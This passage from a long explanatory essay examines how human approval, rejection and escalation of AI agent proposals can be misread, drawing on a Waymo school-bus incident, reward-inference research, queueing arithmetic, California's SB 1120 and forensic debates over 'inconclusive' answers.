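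The shop's costs can also leave out losses to customers. If a late refund makes an honest customer miss a rent payment and lose $200, the full cost of a false rejection is $220. The rejection threshold should then be about 98%, and a clerk with only two buttons should approve up to a threshold of 18% instead of 2%.

Professional tennis offers some evidence that the personal consequences of a mistake shift a decision-maker's threshold. From 2006, players could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system could overturn it in front of the crowd. Reversing a wrong "out" call was especially awkward for officials, because the call had stopped the rally and the umpire had to decide whether to replay the point or award it. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 matches from before this kind of review with 589 played under it. For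 balls landing within 20 millimetres of the line, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1.

The officials seem to have shifted towards the mistake that caused them less trouble, with no clear change in their overall accuracy. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so other differences between the matches could explain part of the shift. But officials also changed their calls within a single match after a reversal.

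Baseball umpires reacted in a similar way in 2026, when players could first challenge ball and strike calls before an automated system. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) found that umpires adjusted their calls near the corrected edge of the strike zone after a reversal, but the effect did not consistently last into the next game. Calls also moved towards the automated zone over the season. This shift is weaker evidence because the league changed the definition of the zone in the same year.

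The AI's proposal may itself change what the reviewer personally stands to lose. Almog and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Albright, which found that recommendations of leniency affected judges' bail decisions even when the risk information stayed the same. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation gets less blame if the defendant later reoffends. A clerk who approves the agent's proposal may also get less blame if it turns out to be wrong, which would lower the clerk's private A while the shop still stands to lose $1,000.

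## How a short answer can be misread

Even if the clerk weighs the consequences perfectly, the agent can misread the answer because it receives the button press without the reason for it. The table lists five things the clerk might mean by pressing Reject on the $900 refund.

| What the clerk means by Reject | What the agent should do | What a wrong guess could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is harmful, because the customer has the laptop | Drop it | The agent offers $850 and a fraudster gets paid |
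| The details are wrong, because the laptop cost $850 | Propose $850 | An honest customer gets nothing |
| Not now, because the courier reports back tomorrow | Wait, then ask again | The agent closes the complaint |
| I don't understand this request | Explain it, then ask again | The agent treats a sound refund as a mistake |
| Stop the whole task | Stop everything | The agent tries another way to pay the customer |

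LangChain's default rejection message is the same in all five cases. Its instruction not to retry suits the first case but not the third, where the clerk wants the agent to ask again.

Approve is ambiguous too, but this is harder to notice because the $900 refund goes out whatever the clerk meant. The clerk may think that the refund is correct, that it is $50 too high but not worth an argument, or that checking for fraud is the fraud team's job. The third meaning is the most dangerous if the fraud team sees the approval and assumes the clerk has already checked for fraud.

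A clerk may also approve a small refund despite doubts about the customer, because a mistake would cost little. If the shop later assumed that every customer with an approved refund was honest, it would be wrong about some of them.

### One answer for several actions

An agent may ask for one answer to several actions. Suppose it proposes to pay the $900 refund, close the complaint and send a $50 voucher, and the clerk values these at 10, 3 and −5. The total is 8, so the clerk approves, and the voucher goes out even though the clerk objects to it. If the voucher were for $500 and the clerk valued it at −20, the total would be −7. The clerk would then reject everything, and the customer would not get the refund because of the voucher.

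Three separate requests would allow eight combinations of answers, but a single request allows only two. However, splitting the bundle would make the clerk answer three times and could separate actions that make sense only together. For example, closing the complaint without paying the refund would be worse than doing neither. It would probably be best to keep the refund and the closure together and ask about the voucher separately.

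People often want to split such bundles when they can. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US, separately for each piece of data, whether an imaginary AI assistant could share it with other services. For entertainment and smart-home tasks, about 85% would share either everything or nothing, so one answer would have been enough for them. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did so. Some participants would share their tax filing status but not their social security number, and a single button for "your tax data" would have forced them to share both or neither.

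### The school bus in Austin

Sometimes the system asks reviewers a question of fact, rather than for approval of a proposal, and then acts on the answer. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how remote staff help the company's driverless taxis, mainly by answering questions. For example, a car that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones might ask which lane they are meant to close. If the remote agent (a person, in Waymo's usage) marks the left lane as closed, the car may take the right one. The answer affects where the car drives, even though the agent has only described the cones.

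One such answer is now part of a federal investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes the sequence of events in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals on to stop and stay stopped.

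An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and the car behind it then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody crashed.

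The agent's answer was wrong, because the vehicle was a school bus with its signals on. The NTSB has not determined why the agent answered "No" or the probable cause of the incident, so any explanation is conjecture. But the question covers two facts, and "No" doesn't show which one the agent was denying. The agent may have thought that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the video was too unclear to say yes. The passing traffic may also have suggested that the bus had finished loading, but none of these thoughts is the same as "the car may go".

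An "unsure" button might have helped, but only if the agent had doubts and the software kept the car stopped after that answer. Such an option may have existed, since NTSB's account does not list the answers available to the agent.

Different wording might also have helped. "Can you see flashing red lights or an extended stop arm?" is only about what is visible, and a "No" is harder to misinterpret. "Should the car pass this bus now?" makes the consequence obvious and might have prompted a second look, but the agent would then be making a driving decision, which Waymo wants to leave to the car. Neither question would have helped an agent whose screen didn't show the lights.

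The agents' working conditions may also matter. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that an answer takes seconds on average. The company judges agents on correctness and handling time, and it withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake until they have retrained. These measures reward agents for looking at the video carefully but also for doing so quickly.

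### When a fact becomes permission

Waymo maintains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents only advise, and that the car's own system can use or reject what they send. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, found that every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report treats the Austin case as a reason to doubt this, because the car acted on the wrong answer.

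Writers on driverless cars disagree about how to describe remote help for these cars. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes remote staff as giving "high-level guidance or authorization" to a car that remains responsible for its actions. The safety researcher Philip Koopman is more critical, and suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that during the few seconds a car waits for remote help, it could count as Level 2, a category for driver assistance that a person has to supervise.

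In the Austin case, the "No" worked as permission, whatever Waymo calls it, if the car would otherwise have stayed where it was. If the car was about to set off anyway, the answer made little difference. The NTSB's sequence of events fits the first possibility but doesn't prove it, because Waymo's cars resolve most of their questions themselves before an agent replies.

A system that really treats an answer as advice should combine it with its own evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car thinks there is a 90% chance that it is facing a school bus with active signals, and that agents are right 98% of the time. The agent answers "No". The chance that the signals are active is then:

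(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

A 16% chance of illegally passing a bus that is loading children is far too high when the car can wait a little longer. A car whose initial estimate was 90% should therefore stay put after one "No" and ask again, perhaps with a different agent. If the initial estimate had been 10%, the same answer would have lowered it to about 0.2%.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final NTSB report to take 12 to 24 months. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Waymo had updated its software to prevent cars from passing school buses after first slowing or stopping, but most of the violations came after the company said the update was complete. Waymo, quoted in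 Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The query covers the software's general behaviour around school buses, so the remote agent's mistake is probably only part of the problem.

### What a system can learn from a click

The Austin answer affected one car on one morning. Software that learns from its reviewers can repeat a misreading many times, because it uses old answers to guess what people want in new cases.

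Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general way to make such guesses. They treat any human response to a robot, from a spoken instruction to a shove, as a choice from a set of options. People usually choose what they value most, but not always. The probability of an answer is:

P(answer) = exp(β × value of that answer) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

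The value is how good the reviewer thinks the answer's result would be, and β measures how reliably the reviewer picks the best option. The reviewer answers at random if β is 0 and almost always picks the best option if β is very large. With β at 1, each extra point of value multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7, so its probability rises steeply at first and then levels off near 100%.

The software then estimates the reviewer's values from the answer. It starts with several guesses about those values, calculates how probable the answer would be under each guess, and gives more weight to those that make it more probable.

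To learn from an answer, the software needs to know what the answer stands for, which Jeon and colleagues call its "grounding". If someone switches off a moving robot, "off" stands for the robot staying where it is, so the robot can learn that the person preferred this to whatever it was about to do. Punishment is harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished robots according to how well the robots did compared with what people expected, so they interpret a punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour.

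Reject has the same problem. A system might conclude that the clerk prefers no refund to a $900 refund, when the clerk expected $850 and prefers that to $900. The system would then learn to pay refunds less often instead of learning to pay a different amount.

### The option that wasn't there

The software also needs correct information about which options the reviewer had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a system is wrong about the available options. In their example, a robot watches someone buy an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shopper hasn't noticed a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. The robot assumes the shopper saw both, and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

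The same mistake can happen with an approval screen. Suppose the clerk values the $900 refund at 2, an edited refund of $850 at 10, and no refund at 0. The screen has only Approve and Reject, so the clerk approves. With β at 1, the formula gives an 88% chance of approval.

Now suppose that the system learning from the clerk uses a model of the screen that wrongly includes an Edit button. It initially assigns equal probability to two possibilities. Either the clerk values the edited refund at 10, or the clerk values it at 1, which is less than the value the clerk places on the original refund.

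| | If the edit is worth 10 | If the edit is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of Approve with two buttons | 88% | 88% |
| Chance of Approve with an Edit button | 0.03% | 67% |

A system that accounted for the two buttons would learn nothing about the edit, because the clerk would probably approve whether or not they wanted it. The mistaken system assigns almost no probability to someone who wanted $850 approving $900, so after one click it puts the odds that the clerk prefers the original refund at about 2,000 to 1. If it then stops asking and always pays the original amount, the clerk gets 2 each time instead of 10.

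A more cautious system might set β at 0.1, on the assumption that clerks are careless. One approval would then shift its odds only to about 1.5 to 1, but 20 similar approvals would shift them to about 2,700 to 1, so collecting more answers would strengthen the mistaken conclusion.

Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes and tested them with simulated people and robots in small grid worlds. Each robot watched a person demonstrate a route past lava, inferred the person's values and planned its own route. The researchers measured "regret", or how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options.

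The refund example belongs to a class in which the system's list contains all the reviewer's real options plus a better one that the reviewer didn't have. Average regret in this class was 0.23. Median regret was zero in every class, which means that many of the errors did no harm.

The worst class had an average regret of 2.06. In that class, the best option is again only on the system's list, but the reviewer also has options that are missing from that list. Suppose that pressing Reject would close the customer's complaint for good, and the clerk approves an excessive refund to avoid this. If the system doesn't account for that consequence and its list includes editing the refund or waiting, the clerk seems to have picked the worst option available. The system may then infer that the clerk likes overpaying customers.

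Freedman and colleagues used toy worlds and mostly picked the options at random, so their figures don't predict how much a real shop would lose. The figures still suggest that some mistakes about the options are much more harmful than others.

Unlike the robot in the supermarket, approval software can record which buttons it displayed with every answer, which can prevent the simplest version of the mistake. But a displayed button isn't always a real option. The clerk may not have noticed Edit, may not have permission to use it, or may think it sends the case back to the end of the queue.

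This also affects what a system can learn from the type of answer a person gives. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it, which suggests that a correction would not have been enough. They call this a "meta-choice". Likewise, a clerk who rejects a refund when Edit is available may be signalling that no amount would be right, but only if the clerk knew about Edit.

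Even with the right list of options, the system learns the reviewer's values, which may differ from the shop's. A clerk who gets complaints only about delays will teach it that doubtful refunds are fine. If the clerk approved a refund without looking at it, β for that answer was close to zero, so the system should learn almost nothing from it.

### Predicting permissions and code

Wu and colleagues used their participants' answers to build a model that predicts what a user will allow. It combines a language model, which draws on the user's earlier answers, with a method that finds users who answered similarly. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time for the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident.

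Most of the answers in the test were permissions, so always guessing "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time. The model scored 66.9% without any earlier answers from the user, and 77.7% with the user's answers from one to four tasks. The full model still predicted "allow" for 15.2% of the requests that users had refused.

The test also left out the hardest answers. Participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for this time only. Wu and colleagues used only the "always" and "never" answers as ground truth, and on average participants gave these to about 45% of requests. Participants who gave a one-time answer wanted the assistant to ask again, so it is less clear that a model should decide for them.

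A correct prediction can also repeat a user's mistake. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a certain piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A model trained on those answers could predict the next click accurately and still share data that the user would have kept private if they had understood the task better.

Developers also train coding tools on the suggestions that programmers accept or reject. Suppose a developer gives the tool 3 points for each accepted suggestion and subtracts 1 point for each rejected one. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 3p − (1 − p) points on average, so showing any suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance raises the expected score. But the programmer's answers are as ambiguous as the clerk's. A programmer may accept ten lines because they are correct, or because rewriting eight of them is quicker than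 starting from nothing. The programmer may also reject good code because it appeared while they were thinking about something else.

The tool could check how much of the accepted code is still there an hour later. That would help separate "good" from "tolerable", although bad code can also survive if nobody looks at it again.

### Reason codes, "not sure" and read-back

A reason code is a fixed explanation that the reviewer picks along with an answer. After pressing Reject, the clerk might choose from "harmful", "wrong details", "not now", "unclear" and "stop the task". Each code can trigger a different next step without the software having to interpret free text. This would resolve most of the ambiguity in Reject if clerks chose carefully, but choosing takes effort, and a hurried clerk may pick whichever code comes first. The list also needs an "other" option, or clerks with an unlisted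 reason will have to give a false one.

Reason codes for rejections would not have helped in the $850 example, because the clerk approved the proposal. To identify proposals that were only tolerable, a system has to collect feedback on approvals too, perhaps with a second button such as "Approve, but the amount is wrong". Asking about every approval would be a lot of work, so a shop might ask about a random sample.

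A "not sure" option lets reviewers express doubt without rejecting the action. Unlike Escalate, it describes what the reviewer knows and doesn't specify who should answer next, so the designer has to choose what happens after it. The refund can wait, but a car that stops in traffic may create a new danger. How a company judges its staff will also affect how often they use the option. Agents who could lose their certification may choose "not sure" too often if it never counts as a mistake, or avoid it if it counts as slow work.

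Asking again can also cause delays. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met thousands of dark traffic lights and sent a spike of requests for confirmation. This created a backlog that delayed some responses, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School. Sending every "not sure" to a second agent would have made the queue even longer.

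With a read-back, the system displays what it understood and what it will do next, and the reviewer confirms or corrects it. Pilots similarly repeat a controller's instructions over the radio. In Austin, the screen might have displayed "No active school bus. The car will now drive past." An agent who had meant "I can't see any signals" could then have caught the misunderstanding. If the agent had missed the lights, they might have confirmed the message, although the mention of driving past could have prompted them to look at the video again.

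A read-back is probably most useful when a system is about to turn old answers into a standing rule, because a misreading would otherwise repeat and a few extra seconds matter less. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check with the person which options they really had. The system could ask the clerk, "You approved 20 refunds without changing the amount. Should I stop asking about the amount?" The clerk could then reply that they never had a way to change it.

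## What happens after a reviewer escalates

If a clerk escalates a $900 refund to a shared inbox that nobody reads, the customer is in effect refused, but after a longer wait. An escalation only adds delay unless it reaches a named person with more knowledge or authority than the clerk. That person needs the evidence and a deadline, and the payment has to stay on hold until they decide. The clerk also needs to hear the decision, or they may escalate the same kind of refund again.

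The right recipient depends on why the clerk escalated.

| Why the clerk escalates | Who can help | What they need from the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | The courier or the customer | A specific question |
| The facts are hard to judge | A fraud specialist | The tracking history and what looks odd about it |
| The shop's policy doesn't cover the case | Whoever writes the policy | The case and the rule that doesn't fit |
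| The refund is above the clerk's limit | A manager with a higher limit | A recommendation |

A single Escalate button sends all four kinds of case to the same place, so the fraud specialist may have to phone couriers. In content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) makes a similar distinction between missing evidence, such as an absent transcript, and gaps in policy, such as definitions that conflict between regions.

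Language models differ in when they request more facts and when they hand over a case. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) gave three models 50 synthetic patient cases, each at four stages of completeness. A model could make a diagnosis, request one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 resulting situations, at least two models chose differently. When all the evidence on file had already been provided, Qwen requested more half the time, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. The models could not know that the file was complete, but an organization that lets its agent choose who receives an escalation could still find that changing the model changes where its cases go.

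Escalation also improves accuracy only if the recipient is right more often on the escalated cases than whoever passed them on. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study with simulated reviewers, the model would have been right about 93% of the time on the cases it escalated. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

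The handover should include what the clerk has already checked, or the specialist will have to start again from the agent's summary. Only the specialist should be able to release the payment while the case is open, or the clerk might approve a refund that the specialist is about to reject. The software should also check the tracking history again before it sends the money, because the laptop may have turned up since the evidence for the approval was gathered.

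Someone also has to decide in advance what happens if the specialist misses the deadline. Sending the case to a second specialist keeps the decision with a person. If refunds were approved automatically instead, the shop would pay out its most doubtful ones whenever the specialist was too busy to review them in time.

### Who may say no

Escalation also lets an organisation give different reviewers different response options. Before a US health insurer pays for a treatment, it may check whether the treatment is medically necessary, a process called utilization review. A nurse often reviews the request first and can approve it or escalate it to a physician, but only the physician can reject it.

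California has written a version of this division into law. Under *California SB 1120* (2024), as archived in AGORA, a health plan's staff may approve a request, but only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues may deny or modify one on grounds of medical necessity.

SB 1120 also covers AI tools, which "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care based in whole or in part on medical necessity. A licensed professional must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The law took effect on January 1, 2025, and does not ban AI from the process, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* interprets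 the law as allowing AI tools to assist with a review but leaving the decision on medical necessity to the professional.

It is less clear whether software may approve a request by itself. The list of prohibited actions doesn't include approval, but the next sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for a licensed professional, and an automatic approval looks like one. The ban on delaying care is also unclear, because software that flags a request for a physician makes the patient wait. A prompt referral is probably fine, but sending doubtful requests to the back of a long queue might count as a prohibited delay.

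The statute has rules for most of what an escalation needs. The plan must decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to their health. If it will miss the deadline because it needs an expert reviewer, it must tell the patient and the provider in writing, specify the expert and give the expected decision date. When it notifies the provider in writing of a denial, delay or modification, it must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The regulator can impose a penalty for each missed deadline.

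Removing the nurse's Reject button makes denial slower and more expensive than approval, which is reasonable when a wrong denial could leave a patient untreated. When the greater risk is a wrong approval, such as letting a coding agent delete a database, it makes more sense to let one person reject but require a second person to approve.

Because the nurse cannot reject requests, even hopeless ones have to go to the specialist. The specialist also cannot tell from the referral alone whether the nurse is unsure or is certain that the answer is no.

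### The specialist's queue

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 200 refunds an hour, and one specialist can handle 24 escalated cases an hour. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, most take a short time but a few take much longer, and the specialist handles them in the order they arrive. If λ cases arrive per hour and the specialist can handle μ, the mean time from escalation to answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

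| Share escalated | Cases per hour | Mean time to an answer | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 4 minutes | 0.7 |
| 10% | 20 | 15 minutes | 5 |
| 11% | 22 | 30 minutes | 11 |
| 11.5% | 23 | 1 hour | 23 |
| 12% | 24 | Never settles | Keeps growing |

At a 12% escalation rate, cases arrive on average exactly as fast as the specialist can handle them. The backlog still tends to grow, because the specialist can't make up the time lost whenever the queue is empty. At 15%, the backlog grows by six cases an hour, leaving 48 cases, or two hours' work, after an eight-hour day.

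A clerk sees only part of the delay that an escalation causes. When 20 cases arrive per hour, each extra case adds about 90 minutes of waiting, 15 for the case itself and 75 for other people's cases. At 23 per hour, it adds about 24 hours, 23 of them for other cases. The $5 cost of an escalation in the clerk's decision rule covers only the supervisor's time, so it should be higher in a busy shop. At $15, the clerk would approve refunds with up to a 1.5% chance of fraud instead of 0.5%, and reject those above 25% instead of 75%. The clerk would then escalate fewer cases.

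Hiring a second specialist helps more than one might expect. If the two share one queue, the 12% that overwhelmed a single specialist would get answers in just over three minutes on average.

Escalation rates above 12% are plausible. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of moderation on Reddit, classed 13.54% of about 4.3 million moderation actions as disputed. If the shop escalated the same share of its refunds, specialists would get 27 cases an hour. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, the share of cases escalated rose from 1.7% to 44% as the penalty for missing a problem increased. At 44%, the shop would need at least four specialists.

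If there aren't enough specialists, somebody has to choose which cases they see. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated moderators reviewing tweets in order of how hateful they seemed and how much attention they got in their first ten minutes. Reported staffing was too small for high moderation rates. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hateful posts in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. With ranking, moderators review the same number of posts, but the ones they miss are less harmful or less popular.

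The specialist should concentrate on refunds near the 2% mark, where escalation is most valuable. The shop shouldn't simply rank refunds by how suspicious they look, because the clerk can reject an almost certainly fraudulent refund without a specialist.

### The argument over "inconclusive"

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to judge examiners who don't give a definite answer. A firearms examiner compares the microscopic marks on a cartridge case from a crime scene with those on one fired from a suspect's gun, and can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (a different gun) or "inconclusive". Like a reviewer who escalates, an examiner who reports "inconclusive" declines to commit to yes or no, though nobody else necessarily takes over the decision.

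Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that studies of examiners' accuracy were misleading because they never counted "inconclusive" as a mistake. Epstein and Epstein (2020) work through one of their examples, which had 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. Examiners eliminated 1,421, wrongly identified 22 and called 735 inconclusive. The error rate is 1% (22/2,178) if inconclusive answers count as correct, 1.5% if they are left out, and 35% if they count as errors. One in five examiners called every one of these comparisons inconclusive and so had a perfect score.

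Dror and Scurich accepted that some evidence really is inconclusive. They proposed that independent experts, or the consensus of a study's participants, should decide which comparisons are inconclusive, and that answering "inconclusive" on any other comparison should count as an error. Arkes and Koehler replied that "inconclusive" is a statement that the evidence is insufficient, so it is neither correct nor incorrect. Another objection is that an examiner who correctly identified the gun could be marked wrong because a panel thought the evidence too weak.

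Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, describe eight positions in this debate and conclude that error rates alone can't settle it. A method that always answers "inconclusive" makes no errors but is useless. They recommend publishing how often examiners gave each of the three answers, separately for items that match and items that don't. This seems the best solution for approval interfaces too. A shop that reports only its false approvals can reduce them to zero by escalating everything, but it can't hide this if it also has to publish how many honest refund requests it escalated.

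Such a breakdown also shows that "inconclusive" can be informative. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,811 comparisons by 228 examiners. Only six of the 1,429 definite answers were wrong, but examiners answered "inconclusive" for 36% of the pairs from different guns and only 6.5% of the pairs from the same gun. Including these answers in the total lowered the share of different-gun pairs correctly eliminated from 99.1% to 63.5%. An "inconclusive" made the odds that the guns were different about 5.6 times higher, so it is weak evidence in the suspect's favour.

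One possible reason is that some laboratories forbid examiners to eliminate a gun based on its individual marks. Like the nurse who can't deny a request, examiners there may report "inconclusive" when they think the guns are different but aren't allowed to say so.

In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) estimated how much the third answer, "inconclusive", depends on the person giving it. They compared how much the rate of inconclusive answers varied between examiners with how much it varied between items. The examiners are the cause if, for example, two in eight call everything inconclusive and the others never do, while the item is the cause if everyone finds the same one inconclusive. In a fingerprint study, differences between examiners accounted for 6.5% of the inconclusive answers on matching prints and 15.5% on non-matching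 ones. In a study of bullets, among examiners who sometimes made eliminations, the figures were 53% and 74%. Some of the bullet examiners never answered "inconclusive", while others did so more than 90% of the time.

Firearms examiners may answer "inconclusive" more often when they know they are being tested. In a survey by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022), examiners reported that about 20% of their calls in real cases were inconclusive, whereas the rate in some studies is above 50%. A crime laboratory in Houston mixed test items into ordinary casework, and examiners sometimes noticed. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 analysis by Scurich and colleagues, examiners who had spotted a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive".

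This fits the idea that people use the third answer to avoid being caught making a mistake, but the evidence is weak. For each type of evidence, only three of 11 examiners spotted the tests. The spotting was not randomised, so the tests they recognised may also have been unusual in other ways. Critics have raised further objections, and the journal has opened an investigation into the paper.

The scoring method can itself create this incentive. Suppose an examiner gets one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and c points for "inconclusive". An examiner with a probability p of being right expects p points from a definite answer, and so should give one only if p is greater than c. With full credit for "inconclusive", an examiner who is unsure should never give a definite answer. With half credit, one of the methods that Luby and Kadane list, a definite answer scores at least as well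 on average as "inconclusive", because the likelier of two answers is right at least half the time. To encourage definite answers only from examiners who are at least 90% sure, c should be 0.9.

### Receiving a deferred case

Experiments suggest that people judge a case somewhat differently when an AI system passes it to them, although engineers often assume that they don't. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, based on 45 real hospital cases. A patient could need antibiotics, diuretics, steroids, any combination of these or none. Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with predictions from an AI model. For 134 of the clinicians, the software hid the model's wrong predictions and displayed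 "the model defers to you" instead.

Clinicians working alone made the right decision 62% of the time on conditions that the model tended to get wrong, compared with 50% when they saw its predictions. Replacing the predictions with a deferral message recovered part of this loss. But clinicians who saw the message failed to treat conditions that needed treatment more often than when they worked without AI, particularly if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the message as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it didn't mean that. Jabbour and colleagues also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it would probably hide fewer of the wrong ones.

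The mix of deferred cases can also affect how accurately people judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, showed that AI systems tend to defer the kinds of case that were rare in their training data. They then asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants classified 72% of the smooth images correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were smooth. The pattern was similar when most images were non-smooth.

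This is surprising, since one would expect people to overlook the rare type. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubb themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the lopsided groups, a participant who switched answers was more likely to be wrong after a longer run. A fraud specialist whose cases are nearly all fraudulent might similarly approve a fraudulent one because so many in a row seems unlikely. The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so the effect may be smaller for a specialist. Telling specialists what mix to expect would be an easy precaution in any case.

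### Too many escalations and too few

Reviewers may escalate too often if it lets them pass on the blame, or avoid escalating altogether if their managers count every escalation as slow work.

When some reviewers escalate too much, others may escalate too little. If a few nervous clerks push the escalation rate from 10% to 11.5%, the average wait rises from 15 minutes to an hour. A colleague with an angry customer on the phone may then decide alone, including on the refunds that most need a specialist. The average escalation rate could look normal even though cautious clerks escalate too much and hurried ones too little.

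Comparing clerks is a better way to detect excessive escalation than checking how often the specialist approves. If the software distributes refunds at random and one clerk escalates 40% while the others escalate about 10%, the difference probably comes from that clerk. A specialist who approves nearly everything may still be seeing the right cases, because a clerk is right to escalate even at a 1% chance of fraud.

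The shop could discourage clerks from escalating to avoid blame by asking them for a provisional answer first, such as "I would approve this, but the address is new". The clerk then stays partly responsible, and can later compare that answer with the specialist's decision. The shop could also count the time each escalation takes when it evaluates clerks. A strict 10% limit on escalations would keep the queue short, but it would force clerks to guess during a wave of fraud, when they most need help.

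Clerks who escalate too little need a faster specialist and a manager who doesn't count the waiting time against them. The shop could also set a rule that sends some refunds straight to the specialist. It could have the specialist check a random sample of the refunds that clerks approved alone, because otherwise no one would notice a missed escalation until the money was gone. Checking two refunds an hour would raise the specialist's load from 20 cases an hour to 22 and double the average wait, unless the specialist left the checks for quiet periods.

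These remedies follow from the incentives, but none of the studies above tested them in a working approval queue. Research on choosing which cases to escalate has a similar gap. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) has several AI agents judge the same post and compares their reasons as well as their verdicts. This method was better than simpler measures of uncertainty at identifying posts on which human annotators disagreed. The paper did not test whether the method would improve decisions or save reviewers time, leaving that to a future study with people.

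When it's unclear whether to escalate a case, escalating is the better choice as long as the specialist has time to spare. Once the specialist is nearly at capacity, an unnecessary escalation can delay every case behind it, and hiring a second specialist will probably help more than asking reviewers to use better judgment.

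## How repeated requests turn approval into habit

Suppose a new clerk opens the tracking history for every refund. Each check takes about a minute, and 199 out of 200 refunds turn out to be fine. One busy afternoon, the clerk skips the checks. The queue gets shorter and nobody complains, because someone who gets a $900 refund by fraud has no reason to report it.

If one refund in 200 is bad, a clerk who approves 100 without looking has a 61% chance of making no mistake. If the clerk does make one, the courier's report may arrive weeks later and go to someone else, so the clerk gets almost no feedback on misses. Stopping an honest refund takes up the clerk's time immediately and may lead to an angry phone call. Each of these conditions makes it easier to keep pressing Approve, as does the large number of similar requests.

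The checks may still be worthwhile for the shop. If they catch half of all frauds, each check saves $2.50 on average, compared with an assumed 50 cents for a minute of the clerk's time. But the clerk sees, on average, 399 checks that save nothing for each one that saves $1,000.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Some of this is a choice to save effort, but habituation can also affect a reviewer who means to read every request.

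### Why people miss rare targets

Radiology researchers were the first to worry that people overlook things they seldom find, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues then tested the idea in what became the classic laboratory experiment on the subject. Participants did an artificial baggage-screening task in which the researchers varied prevalence, the share of searches that contained a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when prevalence was 50% and 30% when it was 1%.

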